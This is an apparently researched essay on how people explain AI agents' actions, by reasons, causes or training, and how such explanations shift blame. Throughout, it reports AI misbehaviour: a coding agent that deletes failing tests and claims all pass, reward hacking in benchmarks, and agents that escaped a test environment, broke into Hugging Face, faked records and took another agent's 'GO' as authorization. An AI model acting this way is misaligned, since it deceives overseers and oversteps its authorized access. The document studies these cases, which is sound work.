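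This fits the data, but so does the simpler idea that people explain a robot's actions by what it wants because it is a convenient way of speaking, and deny that it wants anything when asked. The two studies also differed in more than the question they asked. Kopecka and Such described their robots as working autonomously in a home and explaining their actions, which by itself suggests some ability to plan and process information.

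People's predictions can show whether they use the beliefs they attribute to a robot. In the "Sally-Anne" task from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. An adult knows that Sally will look in the basket, because she still believes the marble is there. In *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020), adults did a version of the task with a robot as the protagonist, and some of them answered incorrectly.

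Perhaps these adults don't treat robots as having beliefs, whatever they say about them. Or they may have thought the robot had some other way of tracking the object. Thellman and de Graaf point out that robots perceive the world differently from humans and that people may not readily understand their perspective. Someone who thinks the robot gets a signal from a camera in the ceiling should predict that it will look in the right place, even if she is convinced it has beliefs. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to tell every participant exactly what the robot can detect.

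In an online survey experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video in which a man or woman tried to deceive a Pepper robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. This is a belief about someone else's mind, and Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs. The same participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation over resources.

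A figure of speech wouldn't normally affect how people negotiate, so this is some evidence that they take the attribution seriously. But participants chose their own explanations of the robot's behavior, and those who thought it had seen through the trick may simply have considered it cleverer and therefore a tougher opponent. People can consider a chess program a tough opponent without thinking it has a mind. Four out of five participants did not attribute such a belief to the robot at all.

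A better experiment would combine several of these measures. Participants could explain in their own words why the records system deleted the file, and then learn that it deletes any file that shares 95 percent of its text with another. Those who had said that it "thought" the file was a duplicate could then choose whether this was literally true, a convenient way of speaking, or wrong. Some might reasonably answer that matching the text *is* how the system thinks, so the technical explanation would give them no reason to change their description. The experimenter should therefore also ask what they would say about a spam filter, which sorts messages in much the same way but which few people would credit with thoughts.

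## What it means to explain an AI system's action by its training

A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, to repair a billing program. The program comes with 40 tests, short scripts that each check one thing the program should do, and three fail. The agent later reports that every test passes, but the programmer finds that it deleted the three that failed.

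One of her colleagues says that a bug in the agent's command for clearing temporary files wiped part of the test folder. That is a cause explanation, like saying that the clerk picked up the wrong folder. Another says that the agent was trying to get all the tests to pass and saw that deleting three would do it, which at least looks like a reason explanation. A third says that during training the agent's developers rewarded runs in which the tests passed. This is a training-history explanation, because it explains what an AI system did by its training data, its rewards or some other step in its development.

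Real agents do similar things. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent passes an evaluation without doing the intended task, and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives the examples of writing the expected answers into a program and changing its tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the problem with 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build the core of an operating system. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features. The most capable agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some of the gap may come from mistakes rather than reward hacking, since features that work separately can easily fail in combination.

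### Data, rewards and instructions

The language model that chooses the agent's next step is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting text, most of it written by people. This text includes a great deal of code and discussion of code, so the model learns how programmers fix code, and presumably also that some of them remove inconvenient tests.

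In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later in training, the agent attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader scores each attempt. The training software then changes the weights so that whatever the agent did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Suppose the score is the share of tests that pass. Deleting the failing tests then earns full marks, just as fixing the code would, so the agent will tend to delete tests more often, even though no developer wanted this.

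The word "reward" is a little misleading, because the reward is a number that the training software uses to change the weights. The agent doesn't receive anything it could enjoy or save up, and it may never learn what the number was. So we can't conclude from the rewards that the agent wants rewards, or even that it wants tests to pass. Training could have given it that goal, or another goal that usually leads to the same behavior, such as getting the programmer to accept its work. It could also have given the agent only a habit of removing whatever produces an error message.

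Unlike training, instructions don't change the model's weights. They are text that the agent receives with the task, such as "don't touch the tests," so it can consider them when it acts, much as the clerk can consider her manager's orders. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* reports that telling agents not to replace missing dependencies (outside software that a program needs) made them do it less, but didn't stop them. The samples were small, but if agents with the same training behave differently under different instructions, their training can't fully explain what they do.

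### One sentence, two explanations

Suppose the programmer hears only that the agent deleted the tests because its developers had rewarded runs in which the tests passed. If she thinks the agent has beliefs and goals, she will probably take this as a causal history. On this reading, the rewards led the agent to treat passing tests as its goal, and it deleted the three tests to achieve it. The deletion is then intentional, like the clerk's shredding of the file.

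If she thinks of the agent as complicated software with no reasons of its own, she will take the explanation to be purely causal. The rewards changed the weights, and the weights produced a delete command. On this reading, the agent didn't delete the tests intentionally, any more than a burst pipe intends to flood an office.

The same ambiguity can arise with people, but listeners usually resolve it without noticing. When Malle's Anne is polite to her guests because somebody taught her to be, listeners assume that she also had some reason to be polite. They may not assume that a coding agent had a reason for what it did, so their opinions about AI minds can determine which kind of explanation they hear. Malle's coders would also have trouble classifying an explanation that cites the agent's training.

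A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying what the training led to:

| Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|
| Left open | "It deleted the tests because its developers had rewarded runs in which the tests passed." |
| Causal history | "Its developers had rewarded runs in which the tests passed, so it came to treat passing as its goal. It deleted the three tests because it saw that they would fail." |
| Plain cause | "Its developers had rewarded runs in which the tests passed, and this left it with an automatic response to error messages. It deleted the three tests without any goal in doing so." |

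Both wordings mention the same training, but the causal-history wording also gives a reason for the action, while the plain-cause wording states that there was none. If listeners judge the agent differently after hearing them, they may be reacting to whether the agent had a reason.

Faults can be ambiguous as well. Jacovi and colleagues (2022) describe a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drives too fast, and then an undetected bump throws it off the road. The debris changes how the car represents the sign, while the bump contributes to the crash without changing any of the car's representations.

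A bug that wipes the test folder is like the bump. But if a bug made the three tests look like empty files, the agent might delete them on purpose because it took them for clutter. That bug, like the debris, would be part of the history of the agent's reasons.

Jacovi and colleagues warn that when an explanation leaves out part of this story, listeners may fill it in wrongly. They base this warning on earlier psychological research and didn't test it on listeners. If they are right, explanations that cite training history are particularly at risk of being misunderstood, because they usually leave out how the agent saw the situation.

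### Two accounts of a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' apparent goals in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 records of what the agents wrote and did.

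Each agent was supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents' tasks turned out to be impossible. These agents found another way to work out the flag, but believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using the weakness. So they looked for information about the scoring program, and came to hope they would find some at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the flag.

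This is a reason explanation because it cites a desire to pass the test and a false belief about what passing required. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The model identified an interest in the scoring program in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. It classified the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

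The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how the behavior arose in training. But OpenAI explained the behavior partly by training in a technical report published the same day. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, got the original and copied it. It received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In at least one of those runs, agents had also increasingly probed the computer systems around them.

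OpenAI explains the agents' unauthorized messages to one another somewhat differently. It had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalized this to channels it hadn't approved. So someone who explains misbehavior by training can point to rewards for the misbehavior itself or for acceptable behavior that resembles it.

The explanation reads most naturally as a causal history, because OpenAI also describes the agents as reasoning about how to get around obstacles. But a reader who doubts that AI systems have reasons could read the statement that rewards reinforced cheating as describing a plain cause.

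OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. If agents were rewarded for cheating and then cheated more, the rewards are an obvious possible cause, but the agents may also have cheated more because they were getting better at finding flaws. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for a wider audience, OpenAI rightly writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the agents did in the test.

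OpenAI doesn't blame training alone. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model compromises computer systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

The two organizations also describe the agents' reasons slightly differently. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents were trying to find solutions online, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. But METR found both interests in most agents, and OpenAI also describes agents that kept going because of what they believed about the scoring.

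We can't tell from an AI system's training which motive mattered more, because rewards for cheating could explain either one, just as the clerk's old office could explain more than one reason for the clerk's action.

### How training differs from an upbringing

It is tempting to think of training as the agent's childhood, but there are several differences:

- Developers design the training. They choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, whereas nobody designed the clerk's old office to teach her to destroy files.
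- Training leaves records. OpenAI could go back over millions of attempts and plot how often agents had misbehaved at each stage. Most of what we know about the clerk's past comes from what she and other people remember.
- Training aims largely at performance. A grader scores how well the agent did a task, while parents usually also care whether their child is happy.
- Developers can repeat it. They can train another agent with one reward changed and see whether it still deletes tests. They can also run thousands of copies of the finished agent, all with the same history.
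- The agent had no earlier self that could have resisted. The clerk came to her old office with views of her own, and could have insisted on keeping records. A model typically starts out as random numbers.

A developer can design an AI system's training without intending its results. OpenAI explains that faults in its setup can make a training task impossible to solve as intended, and that agents then sometimes received rewards for solutions it didn't want. In this respect, OpenAI is more like Phillips and Shaw's government that caused a famine by mistake than the one that plotted a raid. Developers can also change what they reward. OpenAI, for example, is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely.

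The point about an earlier self needs qualifying, because reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that has already learned from a lot of text and can write out objections. The agent that copied the original software first wrote out doubts about whether this was a problem for the integrity of the grading and whether it was allowed, then wrote that it just needed to solve the task. A person with such doubts might have had values from outside the job to fall back on, but the agent's doubts came from earlier training, and it received a high reward for ignoring them.

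### What evidence each explanation needs

The explanations of the deleted tests make different predictions:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the agent's tools | The tests disappear whenever the cleanup command runs, until somebody fixes it | The agent listed the three tests in its own delete command |
| The agent's reasons | It keeps failing tests when it learns that a person will check the repair by hand | It deletes failing tests even when this can't help it pass |
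| The agent's training | A version that never received these rewards deletes fewer tests | Versions from before the rewards delete just as many |

If the bug accounted for the whole deletion, it would rule out both the agent's reasons and its training as explanations. But reasons and training can both explain the same act, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

A programmer often can't tell whether the agent had a reason just by reading its code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several kinds of reward hacking by coding agents. Some agents write code that works only for the visible tests, which the programmer can discover by reading the code. Others do "evaluator-aware patching," keeping or changing code because of how they expect the grader to behave. To discover this, the programmer also needs evidence of what the agent expected.

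For one measure in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI judge decided whether an answer was a reward hack by looking only at the task and the final answer, not the reasoning. This is a sensible way to count hacks, but it can't distinguish an agent that set out to fool the grader from one that followed a habit.

An explicit rule can exclude some innocent reasons for an action. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on programming problems with faulty tests, and their instructions always ended with a rule against modifying, deleting or bypassing tests. If an agent deleted a test anyway, the explanation couldn't be that it hadn't received the rule. But some agents could pass a faulty test by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Such an agent might conceivably have trusted the test more than the problem description,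 so its reasoning would still matter to the explanation.

Evidence about training is the hardest for outsiders to get. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

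Outsiders can still watch what an agent does and form hypotheses about its goals, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do. But as these researchers point out, auditing an opaque system depends on whether its developers will disclose their data and design. So although training records make an AI system's history easier to study than a person's, they are mainly useful to the developer, who may prefer one explanation over another.

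### Asking the agent

If the programmer asks the agent why it deleted the tests, it might answer that they were out of date. But the agent writes this answer afterward, as a continuation of the conversation, and, like a person, it could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the deletion.

Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is better evidence because the agent's later steps can build on it. But it may not determine what the agent does. Some agents in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* broke rules they had just quoted.

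METR found that agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but that this very rarely limited what they did. In an example from OpenAI, an agent wrote that it shouldn't harm outside systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO," it treated this as authorization and continued. Someone who had read only its objection would have expected it to stop.

Training can also affect what an agent writes. If developers reward reasoning that looks honest, they may get reasoning that looks honest whatever led to the act. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may have had a side effect. The agents wanted to tamper with the records of their actions to fool the scoring program, but they seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. METR suggests that training may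 have made them unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, or that this lack of concern came from a paper about the test or other background knowledge. METR isn't sure which, even though its investigators could read what the agents wrote.

The records can also be misleading. About 7 percent of those METR examined contained actions that agents had faked, although the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. METR also relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, because there were far too many for its investigators to read. The model often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically, so METR worries that its account of the agents' reasons may be too charitable.

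Stated reasons still have some value despite these problems, because researchers can compare them with behavior. The Hugging Face agents' behavior supports what they wrote about the scoring program. According to OpenAI, many of them were still working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. An agent that thought the flag was enough could have submitted it. Their persistence makes much more sense if they believed that the scoring program would check how they got the flag.

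A researcher could test the coding agent more directly by adding a note to some of its instructions saying that the grader counts only failing tests. If the agent deleted more tests when it got the note but never mentioned it, its stated reasoning would leave out something that affected what it did. If it cited the note and deleted tests only when the note was there, she could be more confident that it had given at least part of its real reason.

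## Whether training explanations change judgments of AI agency and responsibility

In a direct experiment, all participants would be told that a coding agent deleted three failing tests. Some would also be told what the agent was trying to do, and others how its developers had trained it. All of them would then judge how intentional the deletion was and who deserves blame for it. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiment, and no comparison between a system that learned to do something harmful and one whose programmers explicitly coded the same behavior.

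The closest experiments vary how a robot explains what it did, though none of them mentions training.

### An error or a choice

In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. In Malle's terms, the first is a cause explanation and the second is a reason explanation.

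Participants regained trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity when it said it had made an error, but only in its ability when it said it had made a choice. The researchers found no differences between human and robotic partners.

So people seem to care whether a robot made a mistake or a choice, much as they do with a person. If so, a programmer who thinks a training explanation describes only a cause may forgive the deletion as an error, but she may be less forgiving if she thinks training gave the agent a goal.

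But this experiment measured trust, not blame. The reason for the choice was also unattractive, since the partner had cared more about the mission than about the danger. A good reason might have repaired more trust. Elizabeth Phillips and Malle (2025) write that justifications can repair trust in robots "even under moral disagreement." *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* cites evidence that justifications can also reduce blame when a robot violates a social norm. So, as with the clerk, the effect of a training explanation will depend on which reason it replaces.

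In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot did something morally ambiguous and gave one of five explanations: it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what is good, logical, or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, its explanation made no significant difference to their moral judgments. When the robot was in the room, they held it less responsible for behavior related to liberty and oppression if it said it was doing what is normal.

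Saying that something is normal comes closest to a background explanation, so this result gives a little support to the idea that background reduces responsibility. But it is one difference among many comparisons, and "it's normal" can also be a reason, if the robot noticed what others do and decided to fit in.

### Seeing less of a mind

A training explanation might also reduce blame by lowering perceived agency, meaning how able the agent seems to think and plan. This works only if the explanation does lower perceived agency and people blame an agent less when they see it as having less agency.

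The best evidence on whether training explanations lower perceived agency comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained the mechanisms that produce text, the tool video explained what the models are good for, and the companion video described them as social partners with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

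Only the companion video changed these ratings. Participants who watched it rated language models' cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They rated what Chen and colleagues call emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. The machine video didn't reliably lower the ratings. All three videos included the same short introduction to how language models learn from data, so the companion video raised ratings even though it also explained training. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later replicated the effect.

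This is some evidence that people can learn how a model works without attributing less of a mind to it. But many participants may have attributed little mind to it to begin with. The "emotional" group of ratings, which included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will, averaged only 1.75 across all participants. The cognitive ratings had more room to fall, and they didn't. The videos were also about language models in general, whereas being told that developers rewarded an agent for passing tests explains why it did one particular thing, which might affect people's judgments more.

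It is also unclear whether people blame an AI less when they see less of a mind in it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, ran three studies, two of them experiments, and found that people who perceive a mind in an AI system are more likely to blame it. But when Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked people to divide the fault for harms in stories involving AI, the share they gave to the AI system barely correlated with how much planning and self-control they attributed to AI (0.12, 95 percent confidence interval -0.02 to 0.25). The two results may be compatible, because participants in the second paper rated the planning and self-control of the AI systems they use every day, not the ones in the stories, and were asked about legal fault, which is narrower than blame.

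According to Drewlo, in *Who's to Blame?*, Louis Longin and colleagues found that people strongly perceive AI assistants as tools but still see them as sharing responsibility with their users.

The wording of a story also affects these judgments. In the seven experiments of *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), participants read about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's mental states, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but rated its action as equally intentional either way. For the human, both ratings were higher when the consequences were bad, as in Knobe's story about the chairman.

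When the researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants were more inclined to see good consequences as intended than bad ones, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a guilty mind.

If they are right, "its developers had rewarded runs in which the tests passed" could make people more charitable toward the coding agent simply because it mentions nothing the agent wanted or knew. The effect would then have nothing to do with training, and a sentence about the weather should produce it too. But the researchers changed both the stories and the question, so the reversal could also come from the question. In the original stories, judgments of the robot's responsibility changed when judgments of its intention did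 not, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

### How much people blame a machine to begin with

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants rated AI systems' moral responsibility significantly above the midpoint of the scale. This leaves room for a training explanation to reduce blame.

Whether people blame machines less than humans depends on the case. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used a dilemma in which the agent can let four people die or sacrifice one person to save them. People blamed a human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel judgments in the United States and Japan. (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published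 a further article on the dilemma in 2025.)

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes a military dilemma in which a strike could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human drone pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied driving, medical and military decisions and found that participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, with no difference between humans and machines.

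*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested whether blame for a harmful act depends on whose idea it was. In one version, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. In another, the user tells it only to make money, and the system decides to hack the accounts. Other participants read the same stories with the roles reversed, with an AI system giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking. The table shows average blame for whoever hacked the accounts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

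| Who hacked the accounts | Told to hack them | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 47 | 74 |
| Person | 87 | 94 |

People blamed the AI system less than the person in both versions, but a rating of 74 is still substantial blame. The AI system's blame was about 26 points lower when somebody else had thought of the hacking, while the person's was only about 7 points lower. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as acting under the user's control, whereas a person can refuse.

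This could mean that an outside source for an act excuses machines more than people. If training works as instructions do, a training explanation should reduce blame for an AI system more than a life history reduces blame for a person. However, the person's ratings were near the top of the scale, where differences tend to shrink. Instructions also differ from training. A user who ordered the hacking is another person who wanted the accounts hacked, but developers who rewarded passing tests may not have wanted the tests deleted.

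Carro and Lagnado also wrote a version in which the AI system chose its own goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society, and hacked the accounts to get some. Its average blame was 73, almost the same as when it was trying to carry out an innocent request. Perhaps people care whether an AI system decided to do something harmful but not very much about why. That would be an important difference from the path model, in which the reason for an intentional act matters a great deal. But one pair of stories is weak evidence for it, since some participants may have found the power-seeking system hard to believe.

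### Adding a developer

Explaining an AI's behavior by its training introduces the developer as another party. Carro and Lagnado studied how mentioning a developer changes the blame everyone else receives, although they did not describe the training. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had discovered during testing that the AI system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the system chooses to hack, the developer had skipped the tests.

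Participants gave the developer high ratings for causing the harm, whether it had ignored the tests or skipped them. Their ratings of the user were lower than in the earlier experiment, particularly when the system had chosen to hack. Their ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. They still seemed to shift blame away from the user when Carro and Lagnado divided the AI system into a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system had chosen to hack, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had acted the same way.

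These results don't fit well with the idea that a training explanation moves blame from the AI system to its developer. When participants learned that the developer had behaved badly, they became more lenient toward the user, not the AI system. But that developer had released a dangerous system, not taught it to be dangerous. Someone who reads that the developer's rewards taught the system to hack may well think that the rewards excuse the system.

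### When the shares have to add up

Nguyen and colleagues instead asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to divide the legal fault in stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system that deletes a business's data. Each juror split 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer (the company offering the system), the user and the AI system. About 36 percent of jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story.

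Jurors reasoned differently about how much fault an AI system bore. One juror gave the system 65 percent of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first," and gave no separate blame to the company, which had not been directly involved. Another juror gave 20 percent to a system that leaked a manuscript, explaining that the share was not higher because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that."

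This second juror came up with something close to a training explanation and used it to reduce the system's fault. This is only one person, who may have picked the explanation to fit a verdict already reached. Still, the idea can occur to people without an experimenter suggesting it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same shares for the leaked manuscript:

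| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Juror B afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Juror C afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

Juror A gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the deployer, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. The deployer had 40 of the 85 points that didn't belong to the AI system, so its new share was 47 percent. Juror C gave the victim and the user much more than their proportional shares and even reduced the deployer's share.

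Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where some of the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Depending on the definition, this happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI system. The higher figure counts jurors like B as well as C. So the company that runs an AI system doesn't automatically get the blame that people would otherwise give to the system.

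Courts often need to divide blame by percentage, but percentages are a poor way to study how an explanation affects blame. Suppose a training explanation convinces jurors that the deployer was careless, and they raise its share of the blame from 40 to 55 percent. The other parties' shares must then fall by a total of 15 points, even if nobody thinks the AI system is less to blame. With separate ratings, blame for the deployer can rise while blame for the AI system stays the same, as Carro and Lagnado found for the developer. However, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent lowered blame for the other, whether the other was a human or a machine, so people may sometimes treat blame as a fixed amount.

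*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* suggests that the kind of explanation can affect which human takes the blame. Respondents mostly held the manufacturer responsible when a technical fault harmed the patient, and the surgeon when the surgeon was controlling the robot. When the robot acted autonomously, the surgeon was still the most common choice, but no party got a clear majority. The researchers connect this to Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human near the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

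A bug in a coding agent's tools resembles a technical fault, so people would probably blame whoever made the tools. Training is harder to classify because it comes from the developer, as a technical fault does, but shapes an agent that then acts on its own.

### What to expect from a training explanation

One could argue that if people apply the same standard to AI systems and humans, explaining the coding agent's training should reduce blame at least as much as a life history does for a person. Gill and Cerce found that life histories reduce blame by making offenders seem less in control of who they became. An AI system has even less control over what it becomes than a cruel man, who might have resisted becoming cruel.

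But most people presumably already know that somebody built the coding agent. An offender's terrible childhood is news to them, so they can revise their opinion of him when they learn about it. They may have already taken an AI system's training into account, and this may be part of the reason they blamed the system less than a person in Carro and Lagnado's study. Learning that developers trained the system would then lower blame less than learning about the childhood does, even if people think training excuses the system completely. The drop could also be smaller because ratings that start lower have less room to fall.

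Comparing an ordinary training story with a surprising one can separate these two explanations of a smaller drop. If people have already taken training into account, the ordinary story should have little effect, but a surprising one, such as a disgruntled engineer secretly rewarding the agent for deleting tests, should have more. If the drop is smaller because of the low starting point, the surprising story should also have little effect.

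People may not assume that an AI system's behavior comes from its makers. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then passes by because it is following a programmed route. According to the article, it is unclear whether people will attribute AI systems' behavior to good intentions or simply to programming. Anyone who attributed an intention to the robot would learn something new from hearing about the route.

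Because developers design the training, blame might also *shift to the developers*. Experiments on manipulation found that people excuse an agent more when somebody else intended what the agent did. If the same holds for AI, people should blame the agent less and the developers more when the developers meant it to delete tests. If the developers rewarded passing tests without thinking about deletion, people should blame them for carelessness and excuse the agent less. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest another possibility, that people blame the developers more without blaming the agent less.

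Blame for the AI system could also rise. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, people drew stronger conclusions about disposition from a robot's behavior than from a human's. Such people might take a training explanation as confirmation that the agent is disposed to delete tests. The explanation would then be like learning that Jim, who took his roommate's ice cream, is dishonest. They might also realize that thousands of copies have had the same training.

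### An experiment with eight groups

One experiment could compare most of these predictions. Everyone would read that a programmer asked for a repair to a billing program, and that somebody deleted three failing tests and reported that every test passed. For half of the participants, the somebody would be an employee, and for the other half a coding agent. Participants would also read one of four explanations:

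| Explanation | Employee | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing added) | (nothing added) |
| Reasons | She wanted every test to pass and saw that deleting three would do it | It was trying to get every test to pass and detected that deleting three would do it |
| History | The firm that trained her had rewarded her whenever every test passed | The firm that trained it had rewarded runs in which every test passed |
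| Both | Her reasons and her history | Its reasons and its history |

This makes eight groups. The employee's history involves a training firm so that both stories include an organization that could share the blame. Her story is a little unnatural, but a miserable childhood would be a much worse match for a coding agent's rewards.

As with the clerk, comparing "both" with "reasons" is most informative because only the history differs. If judgments differ between "both" and "history," the reasons caused the difference.

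The "None" condition, which gives no explanation, is useful because people may guess at a reason. They might assume that the employee was lazy and that the agent had a bug. If so, giving the same reasons for both would change judgments of the agent more than judgments of the employee, and researchers should know this before they make other comparisons.

Participants would then rate how intentional the deletion was, how much choice and control the agent had, and how wrong the deletion was. They would also rate how much to blame the agent, the firm that trained it, the company that deployed or employed it, and the programmer who asked for the repair. Each rating would have its own scale from 0 to 100. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) offers a partial model. Its participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant, and rated blame separately for the system, its developer and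 the company using it. They also rated how far each was obliged to make sure the decision was correct.

After these ratings, researchers could ask participants to divide 100 percent of the blame among the same parties, to see how much the results depend on the method. They should also ask people in the "history" groups whether the agent had a goal when it deleted the tests. People who say no have understood the training as simply a cause, so a drop in the blame they assign would mean something different from a drop among people who say yes.

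A second experiment could test whether blame shifts to the developers by keeping the reasons and the history constant and varying only what the training firm intended. The firm could have wanted tests to be deleted, known that it might happen, or never thought of it.

### When is a drop the same drop?

Suppose the history does reduce blame. The following numbers are invented:

| | Employee | Coding agent |
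|---|---|---|
| Blame with reasons only | 70 | 45 |
| Blame with reasons and history | 55 | 38 |
| Drop in points | 15 | 7 |
| Drop as a share of the starting level | 21% | 16% |

The history reduced blame for the employee by more than twice as many points as for the agent, but the two drops are fairly similar as a share of each starting level. Whether training reduces blame "in the same way" as a person's history therefore depends on which measure is used, and either is reasonable.

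The two measures can even give opposite answers about who benefited more. If blame for the agent had fallen from 45 to 32, it would have dropped by 13 points, less than the employee's 15, but by 29 percent, more than her 21 percent. The same is true for any final rating of the agent between 30 and about 35.

Measuring a change in blame as a percentage makes sense if a rating of 40 means twice as much blame as a rating of 20, while measuring it in points makes sense if moving from 70 to 60 is the same change of mind as moving from 45 to 35. Nobody has shown that people use the scale in either way. Researchers should at least choose a measure before they see the results. They could also avoid much of the problem by first finding versions of the story in which people blame the employee and the agent equally. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that this is possible, since changing only the instructions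 raised blame for the AI system from 47 to 74.

The same drop in an average rating can also come from two different reactions. Nearly two thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors never gave the AI system any fault. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people rate the coding agent at 0 and the other 60 rate it at 75, so the average is 45. If all 60 took the training explanation as a partial excuse and lowered their ratings to 63, the average would fall to about 38. It would fall by about as much if the explanation convinced nine of them that software can't be blamed, so that they switched to 0 while the other 51 kept their ratings.

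The experiment would have to be large. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, the standard deviations of the blame ratings were 24 and 35 points, so 30 is a reasonable guess here. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the employee's 15-point drop, researchers would need roughly 63 people in each of two groups. For the agent's 7-point drop, they would need about 290 per group. To detect the 8-point difference between the two drops, they would need about 440 in each of four groups. With only 100 people per group, researchers could easily find a significant drop for the employee and none for the agent, and might wrongly conclude that training doesn't excuse AI systems.
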